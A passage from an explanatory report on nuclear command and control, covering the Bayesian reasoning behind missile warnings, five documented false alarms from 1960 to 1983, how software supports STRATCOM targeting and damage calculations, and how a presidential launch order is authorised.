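People can get the prior badly wrong in either direction. An officer who puts the chance of an attack at one in a billion should still put it at only about 9% after two independent alarms. An officer who expects war will find one alarm almost conclusive. A crisis can also make false alarms more common, for example because the other side is moving forces and firing test missiles. If they become ten times as common, the 91% drops to about 50%, so an officer who raises the prior without allowing for this will be far too confident. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes the false alarm from a new Soviet satellite system in September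 1983, which came during a similarly tense period.

### Should software make the judgment?

The argument for automating the assessment is that computers are faster and more consistent than people and don't get tired. A computer can apply Bayes' rule instantly, while people under stress are bad at estimating the probability that a warning is real. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from different sensors, reduce false positives and confirm threats sooner. Hays adds that clearer warnings could give leaders more time to confer and allow them to consult more people.

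Fatigue is a concern for people when almost every event is harmless, whereas a program would apply the same standard to the last missile as to the first. According to Hayes, a quiet shift at the main satellite ground station typically involves six to 20 missiles, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars.

The human record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had correctly caught the machines' errors in June 1980. But none of the 3,850 missile display conferences involved a real attack, so a system that always answered "no attack" would have done just as well. Crews' success in dismissing false alarms therefore doesn't establish whether they would recognise a real attack. The senators wondered whether crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

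Software would also lack real attacks to learn from, including when it had to estimate the prior. A programmer could enter a prior in advance or write rules for adjusting it, but then the judgment would rest on an engineer's guess from years earlier instead of an officer's knowledge of what is happening that day. Consistency is also a drawback when the data are bad, because identical programs will all make the same mistake. Officers at different command posts may disagree, which prompts them to look again.

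Faster software helps less than it seems to, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and that wait takes up a large share of the flight. Much of the remaining pressure to decide quickly comes from the policy of being able to launch before the warheads arrive. That policy has had critics inside the government, including William Odom, a White House adviser whose critique the National Security Archive (2019) published. Harvey points out that missiles on submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so a President could wait and still retaliate.

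Software is better suited to a supporting role, such as spotting inconsistencies between sensors or calculating how much a new report should change the odds. Even this can weaken the check that dual phenomenology provides. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, warns that Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, may undermine the practice in China. If a program combines a satellite track and a radar track into a single "98% likely" score, the commander can't tell whether the two sensors agreed independently or one strong signal outweighed a doubtful one, and so may not know to ask why the tracks differ.

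## What happened when computers and components raised false alarms?

Warning crews have received reports of attack that other evidence contradicted. Five such alarms between 1960 and 1983 are documented well enough to reconstruct what failed, what the forces did and how people found the error. The evidence is best for 1979 and 1980, because Congress investigated and the government later released memoranda that officials wrote within days of the alarms. Accounts of the other three rely more on journalism and memory. Popular retellings of all five contain details that the documents contradict or don't support.

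### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on 1 October 1960. On 5 October its radars picked up the rising moon, and NORAD received a warning of a missile attack. Designers had expected some false echoes, but nobody had thought of the moon. The Air Force had required the system to reject meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history.

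The moon is far beyond the range of these radars, which was about 2,500 nautical miles. A radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the edge of that range returns in about 31 thousandths of a second, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. The equipment probably matched the moon's echo to a more recent pulse and so placed a huge object within missile range.

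Accounts differ on what NORAD saw. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes a warning of a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles and says NORAD went to its maximum alert level. But *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article published only 18 months after the event, mentions a single missile and says Strategic Air Command (SAC) responded quickly but stopped well short of war. Even if the 99.9% figure is authentic, it would mean little, because the station was still under test. According to Ray, the Air Force did not declare it automatically operable until 30 January 1961, and it had no tracking radar, the component intended to reduce false alarms, until that summer.

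Wright notes that some accounts describe officers calmly checking the system, while others describe "a sense of panic". Either way, the officers recognized the error, and scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

### Dead lines, November 1961

The second case occurred during the Berlin crisis in late 1961. At about 5 a.m. one day, a signal board at SAC headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the early-warning radars. No screen showed a missile, but officers knew that an attacker might well destroy the radar stations first. They tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found the lines there dead too.

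General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway. According to Fryklund, the lines came back after just over four minutes, and it was soon clear that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. Power let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after his order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off, and he then returned them to routine alert.

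The backup lines had all passed through one point, and the fault occurred there. The Air Force had worked hard to avoid such a weakness. Ray describes two routes from Thule, one by submarine cable and the other by radio signals bounced off the lower atmosphere, but both ended in Colorado Springs. After the alarm, engineers rerouted the lines so that they no longer met.

The Pentagon did not publish the exact cause. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, dates the alarm to 24 November and attributes it to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay at Black Forest, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to a telephone company's switch and adds that only a bomber's direct contact with one of the radar stations averted a response. The 1962 article doesn't mention this bomber. It says that restoring the lines resolved the alarm, and that even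 bombers already in flight would have turned back unless they received a further order. Fryklund's informants wanted to reassure the public, so their silence about the bomber doesn't disprove the story, but the claim that the bomber's contact alone prevented retaliation has little support.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its main warning computers, known as 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated missiles appeared on the operational display, and the computers automatically sent the warning, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The most useful official account is a memorandum of 20 November from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

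NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and the crew could not immediately tell that the warning was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the level below the one that includes the President. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, but the President was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

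Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or missiles. Brown wrote that the conference "conclusively" judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The heading of a later National Security Archive collection contradicts this, stating that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown wrote his account after an investigation, but he also had reason to defend his department.

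A recorded scenario, which the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable briefing NATO allies, refers to as a "test tape", reached the live display, but investigators never established how. NORAD's commander was unsure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, and later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced. UPI (2019) repeats the popular story that a lieutenant colonel loaded a war-games tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. The State Department also wrongly attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, when there had been none.

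Another well-known story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later Secretary of Defense. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to 9 November 1979, but *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, places that day's alarm in the morning, not the middle of the night. Gates may have misdated a real call. The story fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, since that one began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, its displays showed similar numbers, and Odom listened to the conference call.

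Brown immediately banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Air Force then built a separate test centre outside the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test system but was turned down for lack of funds.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret complaint that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was also troubled by reports that nobody had told the President or the Secretary of Defense at the time. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took it more seriously. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that such false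 alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

### A chip that wrote twos, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. In mid-1980 a failing circuit in the device that assembled the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD's sensors and main computer never indicated an attack, but its crew could not see the error because NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages.

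On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. A more serious alarm followed on 3 June. The timeline below combines the account of Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated, with a NORAD chronology and a report from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
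| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
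| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that the right people had recognized the false indication within two to three minutes. Besides the clear sensor feeds and the implausible pattern of launches, crews could notice that different command posts were seeing different attacks. But recognizing the error did not stop its effects. The duty officer called the more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater explain that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, that conference also triggers protective measures, so an aircraft took off and stayed up for several hours.

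NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again. The alarm almost certainly did not lead to another threat assessment conference, although the GAO report counts it as one. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, reports that officers contained the alarm below that level, and Hart and Goldwater do not list it as a conference either. NORAD afterwards switched to a backup computer.

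A faulty 46-cent chip was probably the main cause of the false alarms, but the diagnosis was uncertain. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter the day after the first alarm that nobody yet knew the cause. Four analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and Brown reported in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. Random twos in the missile counts also do not explain the displays of 9,000 missiles on 28 May and six missiles on 6 June, and nobody has publicly accounted for those other digits.

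NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- NORAD replaced the imitation attack messages with ordinary communications tests.
- Engineers added a check number that the sending computer calculates from each message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and the results differ if a digit has changed on the way.
- NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, and its commander began to release every warning.
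- A secure telephone line between the command centres stayed open at all times, so that people could override a false computer warning faster.
- SAC's duty officer, who previously had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

In November 1979, NORAD's computers automatically forwarded a false attack warning, but by 1981 the commander had to release a warning before it left NORAD.

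### Petrov's night, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began when sunlight reflected from high clouds towards a satellite watching American missile fields, and the software classified the bright spots as missile launches. Soviet satellites watched the fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. His screen reported one launch and then four more, and the computer gave the information its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The published accounts don't describe any change in the readiness of Soviet forces. The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different kind of orbit, which could view the missile fields from another angle.

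The Soviet government never published an inquiry, so most of the story comes from interviews that Petrov and his former superiors gave years later. These differ on several points:

- **His reasons.** Petrov often said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. At other times he stressed his distrust of a new and unfinished system, the lack of confirmation from operators watching the satellite's image, or simply a gut feeling. He also said that he had been only about half sure.
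- **His power over the outcome.** In the popular version, one man kept the alarm from reaching the Soviet leadership. In other accounts, the computers had already passed it to higher headquarters automatically, and Petrov's contribution was to tell those headquarters not to believe it.
- **His treatment afterwards.** Some retellings have the army punishing him for disobedience. Petrov described a reprimand for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm.

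Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so he did not literally "refuse to launch". If he had reported that the attack was real, his report would have gone to senior commanders, who could have waited for radar confirmation. No one can know whether they would have waited in 1983, when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike.

Petrov sensibly reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but this worked because the error happened to look absurd. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have seemed real by the same reasoning, because it was designed to look like a mass attack. The crews rejected that alarm because they could check sensor data that had not gone through NORAD's computers.

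### Which faults did the most damage?

Sensors misread something real in 1960 and 1983. In the other three cases the sensors worked, and the false alarms came from communications lines, test data and a device that assembled messages. Conference records suggest that such faults were much more likely than sensor errors to cause a serious alert.

Nearly all of the 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 were routine, and according to Hart and Goldwater, every routine one followed a real detection or a change to a sensor. NORAD kept no records of machine faults before June 1980, but its spokesmen estimated two or three a year.

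Of the four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months, two began with sensors (the Oregon radar's error and the Soviet submarine exercise) and two came from the test data and the chip. Only about one in 1,900 display conferences therefore involved a sensor event that reached the higher level. NORAD's estimated rate implies three to five machine faults in the same period, two of which reached that level. The numbers are small and the estimate is rough, but a far larger share of machine faults than of sensor events reached the higher level.

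A plausible reason is that crews had routines for dismissing the odd infrared signals they saw every day but rarely saw a finished report of a large attack. A fault downstream of the sensors produced such a report, in the format they had learned to trust.

### Accidents waiting to happen, or safeguards that worked?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. This is because their parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand, and one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because every device adds new interactions. Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces and compared it with the rival view that good organizations can run dangerous technology safely through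 backups, training and constant attention.

The American cases strongly support Perrow's point about safety devices. In 1961, officers thought the backup lines made a simultaneous failure nearly impossible, so the silence looked like an attack. The 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning computers. In June 1980, the false numbers appeared in messages sent only to confirm that the lines worked, and the second alarm came while NORAD was trying to diagnose the first.

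Sagan also argued that officials learned less than they should have, because blaming a cheap chip or a careless officer let them avoid questions about the design. The sequence of events gives him some support. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported "stringent safeguards" against a repeat of the November alarm, but a different fault caused the next one less than three months later. Bowsher (1985), then head of the GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events "have not stopped" and that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the earlier alarms.

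Those who think the safeguards worked point out that every alarm stopped far short of a nuclear launch. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". Brown went further and told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable actions. There was also some learning, as fighters had taken off in November 1979 but none did in June 1980. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The GAO considered the November and June failures preventable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such accidents are inevitable. Sagan would answer that almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know its cause.

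The fact that none of the five alarms led to a nuclear launch is, by itself, only weak evidence that the system was safe. If each alarm had the same independent probability, *p*, of leading to a launch, the chance of no launch in all five would be (1 − *p*)⁵. With a dangerously high probability of 10% per alarm, that chance would still be 59%. Even at 45% per alarm, it would be about 5%.

What people did is better evidence, and at least in the American cases it suggests that the safeguards worked. Bombers taxied or started their engines, but no alarm reached the conference that included the President, and nobody prepared an order to attack. Perrow's second condition was largely missing at this point in the chain, because no machine could turn a warning into a launch and officers had a few minutes to compare sources. Brown's "no chance" is still too strong. In a critique published by the National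 Security Archive, Odom called the warning systems "just not good enough" for launch under attack, a policy that leaves officers less of the time they needed in these alarms.

Sagan was right that new kinds of false alarm would keep appearing, and the senators were right that these stopped well short of war. A false alarm would be harder to dismiss if it looked like a plausible attack, arrived during a crisis and coincided with a real missile test or a sensor failure. Sagan noted that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or serious political tension could have made officers react more strongly. In 1979 and 1980 the crews could check NORAD's display against working satellites and radars, which showed nothing. If those feeds had been down, or had passed through the same faulty equipment, the officers would have had much less evidence for judging whether the alarm was real.

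## How much of nuclear targeting is computed?

Software does most of the calculations in American nuclear targeting, but people set the objectives, the damage goals and many of the rules. Nearly all of this work happens long before any warning of an attack, during months of planning at STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska.

The most detailed public description is U.S. Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994), a partly declassified account of what the command wanted from its planning computers. Censors removed most of its tables. Newer budget documents list many of the same planning steps, so their sequence is fairly certain, but the exact division of work between people and computers today is partly inference.

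### From guidance to a loaded weapon

Targeting starts with presidential guidance on what nuclear forces should be able to achieve. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into detailed instructions. In the 1994 system, planning time ran from when STRATCOM received those instructions until the data were ready to load on the weapons.

| Step | What software does | What people do |
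|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Little or nothing | Set objectives and limits |
| Target list | Stores and sorts records of facilities | Judge which facilities matter |
| Aim points | Calculates where one explosion would damage the chosen facilities | Review the points |
| Allocation | Matches weapons to aim points | Set priorities and review the matches |
| Timing and routes | Calculates flight times, bomber routes and conflicts between weapons | Set tactics and settle remaining conflicts |
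| Analysis | Estimates damage and other consequences | Weigh competing goals and approve the plan |
| Production | Converts the plan into data for each weapon | Load the data and prepare the crews |

The 1994 system served about 140 planners: 30 for targeting, 50 for assigning weapons, 50 for analysis and nine for reviewing quality. It had roughly 20 million lines of code.

The size of the current target list is secret. NRDC, an American environmental group that built its own simulation of the war plan, estimated that the list held about 2,500 targets, about 2,000 of them in Russia (NRDC 2001). The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* describes a new joint project with NRDC to estimate the number and types of targets in Russia and China.

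### The damage calculation

The textbook formula for the chance that one weapon destroys one target is:

*P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)*

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius around the aim point within which half the shots fall. If R equals CEP, the weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If misses follow a bell curve in every direction, only one shot in 16 lands more than twice the CEP from the aim point, so a weapon with an R of 200 metres and a CEP of 100 metres has a 94% chance.

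That figure assumes that the weapon works. If it is 80% reliable, the chance falls to 75%. Two such weapons both fail 25% × 25% of the time, or about 6%, which brings the chance back to 94%. As with warning sensors, this calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but if the target is a mobile launcher that has driven away, both weapons will miss it.

Accuracy matters a great deal against hard targets. NRDC's report, *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, calculates that a 300-kiloton ground burst would severely damage the hardest type of Soviet-built missile silo within 137 metres. It gives the accuracy (CEP) of the American MX missile, since retired, as 91 metres. With these figures, the formula yields a 79% chance of destroying the silo, before any allowance for reliability. If the CEP were twice as large, the chance would be 32%.

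STRATCOM's own measure, damage expectancy, includes more ways to fail. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes the formula from an instruction of June 2020. It multiplies five probabilities:

- the weapon survives until launch;
- it works;
- it gets through the enemy's defences;
- it does not hit the ground on the way;
- its explosion causes the desired level of damage.

The chance that a detonation destroys its target depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, the target's size and hardness, and the distance between the target and the aim point. The overall chance of success is lower because the weapon must also survive until launch and penetrate defences. If it had a 90% chance of surviving and a 95% chance of penetrating, a 75% chance of destroying the target would fall to 64%.

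The reliability and accuracy figures come from flight tests and other trials. The Air Force and Navy must test enough weapons each year to detect a decline of a given size, which is secret. Hayes argues that the result may give commanders false confidence. The armed services separately measure the chance that crews receive a valid order and carry it out in time, but STRATCOM's formula leaves it out, so the final percentage covers only what happens once a crew has committed the weapon.

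### How damage goals drive the number of weapons

The formula doesn't specify how much certainty is enough. Somebody has to set that goal, and a small change in it can have a large effect. With weapons that each have a 75% chance of success, the requirements are:

| Required chance of destruction | Weapons per target | Weapons for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 2 | 2,000 |
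| 95% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 4 | 4,000 |

Two weapons reach 93.75%, which meets a 90% goal but not a 95% goal, so raising the goal from 90% to 95% adds a thousand weapons to the plan. These goals are illustrative because the real ones are secret.

Human ratings of target value also shape the allocation. Suppose a planner has two of these weapons and two targets, A and B, and rates A three times as valuable as B. One weapon on each target gives an expected score of 0.75 × 3 + 0.75 × 1, or 3.0. Two weapons on A give 0.9375 × 3, or about 2.8, so a program that maximizes the score will attack both targets. If the planner changes only A's rating, to five times B's, two weapons on A score about 4.7 and one on each scores 4.5, so the program will assign both weapons to A.

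The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists "Weapon Allocation Optimization" among the planning tools under development but does not describe what the software maximizes. In 1994 STRATCOM decided against a single overall score for plan quality and left the trade-offs between measures of quality "to planner judgment based on the specific planning situation". It also declined to set numerical goals for quality in advance, because the results depended on guidance and the available forces. Planners instead judged each plan against earlier ones.

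### Timing and flight paths

A nuclear explosion can destroy or deflect another warhead arriving nearby, an effect planners call fratricide. To avoid it, they work backwards from arrival times. If a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to reach an area and a submarine's missile takes 15, they arrive 15 minutes apart when launched together, and at the same time if the submarine launches 15 minutes later. NRDC notes that such calculations depend on where and when each weapon is launched. Computers are well suited to this work because, with hundreds of weapons, each timing change can create a new conflict elsewhere.

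Planners must also keep each weapon within its physical limits. For a missile, these include the warhead's re-entry angle. For a bomber, they include range, weight and how steeply the aircraft can bank. The bomber's route must also allow for air defences and refuelling. Software checks the finished plan against these limits, and the weapon's own fire-control system rejects any data it cannot execute. STRATCOM calls this rejection a "field abort" and sets a maximum rate for it.

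These checks can establish that a missile is able to reach its aim point. They can't detect that somebody chose the wrong building.

### How long a plan takes

During the Cold War, the United States had one main plan for a strategic nuclear attack, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). STRATCOM's computerized system for writing it dated from the 1960s, when it served Strategic Air Command and the joint staff that chose the targets. Planners finished or nearly finished each step before starting the next.

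*Strategic War Planning System (SWPS)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) on work in 1998, describes a modernization programme that aimed to cut the time for developing and implementing the SIOP from 18 months to six, and to produce limited options in as little as 24 hours. Part of the saving came from no longer rebuilding the whole plan for routine changes to targets. Another part came from what STRATCOM called a "stable nucleus" of weapon-target pairings, which had historically changed little and which planners could copy from the previous plan.

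The missile-planning software met its performance requirements in a July 1997 test. The testers judged it mainly on how long planning took and how many field aborts resulted. They found no major problems, though they criticized its complexity and error handling.

The 24-hour figure was a goal, and the time from a President's request to a usable option could be considerably longer. STRATCOM's 1994 requirements measured the time for adaptive planning, which means writing small new options during a crisis, only until the plan was complete. That measure excluded approval, sending the plan to the forces, further planning by the units, and any database or software changes that planners needed to make first.

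The successor system is the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). One of its two main parts helps military commands plan together in a crisis. The other, the Mission Planning and Analysis System, covers all American strategic nuclear forces and some conventional ones, according to DOT&E. *Government as the Integrator of a Large-Scale Modernization Effort* (Swanson, Forbes and Roth, 2016) describes it as a family of 15 tools. Some of its software dated from the 1980s, according to the programme's manager in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* (Welsh, 2014).

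An upgrade intended to shorten crisis planning was due for full deployment in June 2018, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Another budget document, *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network*, shows that the Air Force planned a further upgrade with funding through 2023. Neither document gives a new planning time.

### Which forces are available?

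A plan is usable only if its weapons are ready, and a missile may be under repair, a bomber faulty, or a submarine in port. Saltini and colleagues write that automated systems continuously track the readiness of nuclear forces "without manual polling", meaning headquarters does not have to call each unit for an update. They do not name a system or make clear how much of the information people still enter by hand. A sensor can detect a failure in a missile's electronics, but a commander may have to judge whether a bomber and its crew are fit to fly.

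In 1994 STRATCOM required its planning software to incorporate force changes caused by maintenance and operations, and to calculate how they affected the plan's objectives. If a missile becomes unavailable, planners can assign another weapon to its target, accept a lower chance of destroying the target, or leave it uncovered. The software can calculate the effect of each choice, but the best one depends on how much the target matters.

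### Law and civilian deaths

The Defense Department's public report on President Obama's 2013 nuclear guidance says all plans must follow the law of armed conflict. Planners must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and seek to minimize damage to civilians. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told a Senate committee in 2017 that legal advisers take part throughout planning.

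Software can inform this review. The 2017 budget document lists analysis of the "consequences of execution" among the planned upgrades to ISPAN. A program might estimate that moving an aim point by a kilometre would save 50,000 lives but lower the chance of destroying a command bunker from 90% to 70%. Whether to move it is a legal and moral judgment. A program could make it only if someone had already decided how many lives saved would justify a 20-point drop in the chance of destroying the bunker.

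The estimates can be too narrow. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warned that the analyses it drew on covered only "first-order direct effects". They also assumed that each side would strike once, although the office considered longer wars more likely. Casualty figures calculated this way could omit many deaths from hunger, disease and the collapse of medical care.

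### Does the plan limit the President?

Critics argue that planners and their software exclude most of the alternatives before a President chooses. The early SIOP is the clearest case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy, said the plan provided for the "optimum employment" of American forces against targets in the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". A plan can be optimal only for a given aim, and this one treated the Soviet Union and China as a single enemy.

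Insiders have said that civilian leaders knew little of such choices. Daniel Ellsberg, a consultant on nuclear war plans in the Kennedy years, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs had concealed even the existence of their basic planning document from the Secretary of Defense. When the White House asked how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China, the answer was as many as 325 million. General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Air Command and then STRATCOM in the early 1990s, had full access to the plan and later condemned it as absurd and irresponsible. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) reported that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and that even fewer understood how planners derived it from presidential guidance.

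Most of this evidence concerns secrecy and military staffs, and would also apply to a plan written by hand. There is less evidence against software itself, but the 1994 requirements provide some. STRATCOM asked for rules that users could change "rather than hard-coded guidance" wherever practicable, which suggests that programmers had written some policy directly into the code. Changing that policy would require a programmer as well as an order. The stable nucleus poses a similar problem, because copying old pairings saves time but also preserves judgments that nobody has re-examined.

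An omission in the damage model can have the same effect. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden describes how American planners for decades calculated damage from blast but not from the fires that nuclear explosions would start. Underestimating each weapon's effects makes more weapons seem necessary, and a leader who saw only the final damage percentages could not detect the omission.

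Defenders of the system reply that leaders can order new options and have done so. Documents published by the National Security Archive describe the Nixon administration's search for alternatives to a plan that had begun as a single massive strike. In January 1974, Nixon signed a directive calling for more limited options. But he had been in office for five years by then, and the revised plan took effect only in 1976, after he had resigned.

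Planning is much faster now. In a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Harvey compares the Cold War decision to a "multiple choice test" and a modern crisis to an "essay test". In a modern crisis, a President might ask about conventional or cyber responses and how many innocent people a nuclear strike would kill. STRATCOM prepares options in advance and can also write new ones for situations it did not foresee. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, argues that preparation can relieve time pressure whether leaders have minutes, hours or days.

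The reply is convincing for a crisis that lasts days, when a President can reject the first options and ask for others. It is much weaker for a missile attack that leaves less than 30 minutes, because even the 24-hour goal is far too slow. In that case the President can decline to strike, wait, or choose from options planners have already prepared. Even with more time, a new option would normally rely on the same target records and damage models as the old ones, so asking for a smaller strike would not correct an error in either.

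## How does a President's decision become a valid launch order?

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. No published account describes a machine making that choice, or proposing a strike that goes ahead unless the President objects. Computers shape the decision beforehand, through the warning and the prepared options, and transmit the order afterwards. In between, people make the decision, verify the identity of the person giving the order, and turn the order into a message.

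### One person's authority

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the atomic bomb project reported that another bomb would soon be ready. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the President's express authority. In 1948 a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, made this a general policy by reserving the decision to use atomic weapons for the President.

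The President still has sole authority over nuclear forces. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, General Stephen Davis (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that this authority is the "foundational principle of our national defense". Davis heads Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles.

Hays calls the President the sole authority but also writes that the President and the Secretary of Defense "possess ultimate legal authority over nuclear use". The second wording comes from an old Pentagon term, "National Command Authority", that covered both officials. It probably helps explain the common belief that the Secretary must agree to a launch. The Secretary may advise the President and help pass on the order, but no public rule gives the Secretary a veto.

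### The conference and the briefcase

If a warning looks real, the President can join the emergency conference from the White House, Air Force One or an E-4B command aircraft. According to Hays, these conferences follow a script so that information moves quickly and somebody records each decision, and a final "execution conference" oversees sending the order. He cites documents about the 1979 false alarm for this, so today's names and scripts may differ.

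A military aide stays near the President with a black briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment. It has no launch button. Bill Gulley, a former head of the White House Military Office, wrote in his memoir *Breaking Cover* (1980) that an earlier version held a loose-leaf book of retaliation options about 75 pages long, a list of secret sites where the President could shelter, instructions for broadcasting to the public, and a card with codes.

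The head of STRATCOM or another senior officer explains the options. Blair, a nuclear command scholar and former missile launch officer, estimated that this briefing might last as little as 30 seconds in an attack. That is too short to compare plans in any detail, so the President would depend heavily on the officer's summary.

Software supports the conference, but public documents describe what it does without showing its screens. General Davis told the Senate that a new program, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, will provide "reliable communications for senior leader decision-making" and merge older planning systems into one tool that people can use together in real time. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) requests $89.7 million to develop the program, up from $74.2 million the year before.

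Based on what the warning and planning systems produce, the displays probably show the number of incoming missiles, their predicted impact points, the time remaining, the state of American forces and the estimated effects of each option. What a display shows first or leaves out can influence the President's decision, but no launch begins until the President gives an order.

### How many minutes?

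Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and the assessment, the conference and the launch sequence use up much of it. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan wrote that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. No public document sets an official decision time.

This deadline applies only to launching land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A President could instead wait for the first nuclear explosions, or for the whole attack to end. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first explosions, although in 1979 the term meant launching the missiles before they were destroyed. He writes that American plans include elements of all these choices and that the government deliberately leaves adversaries uncertain about which it would follow.

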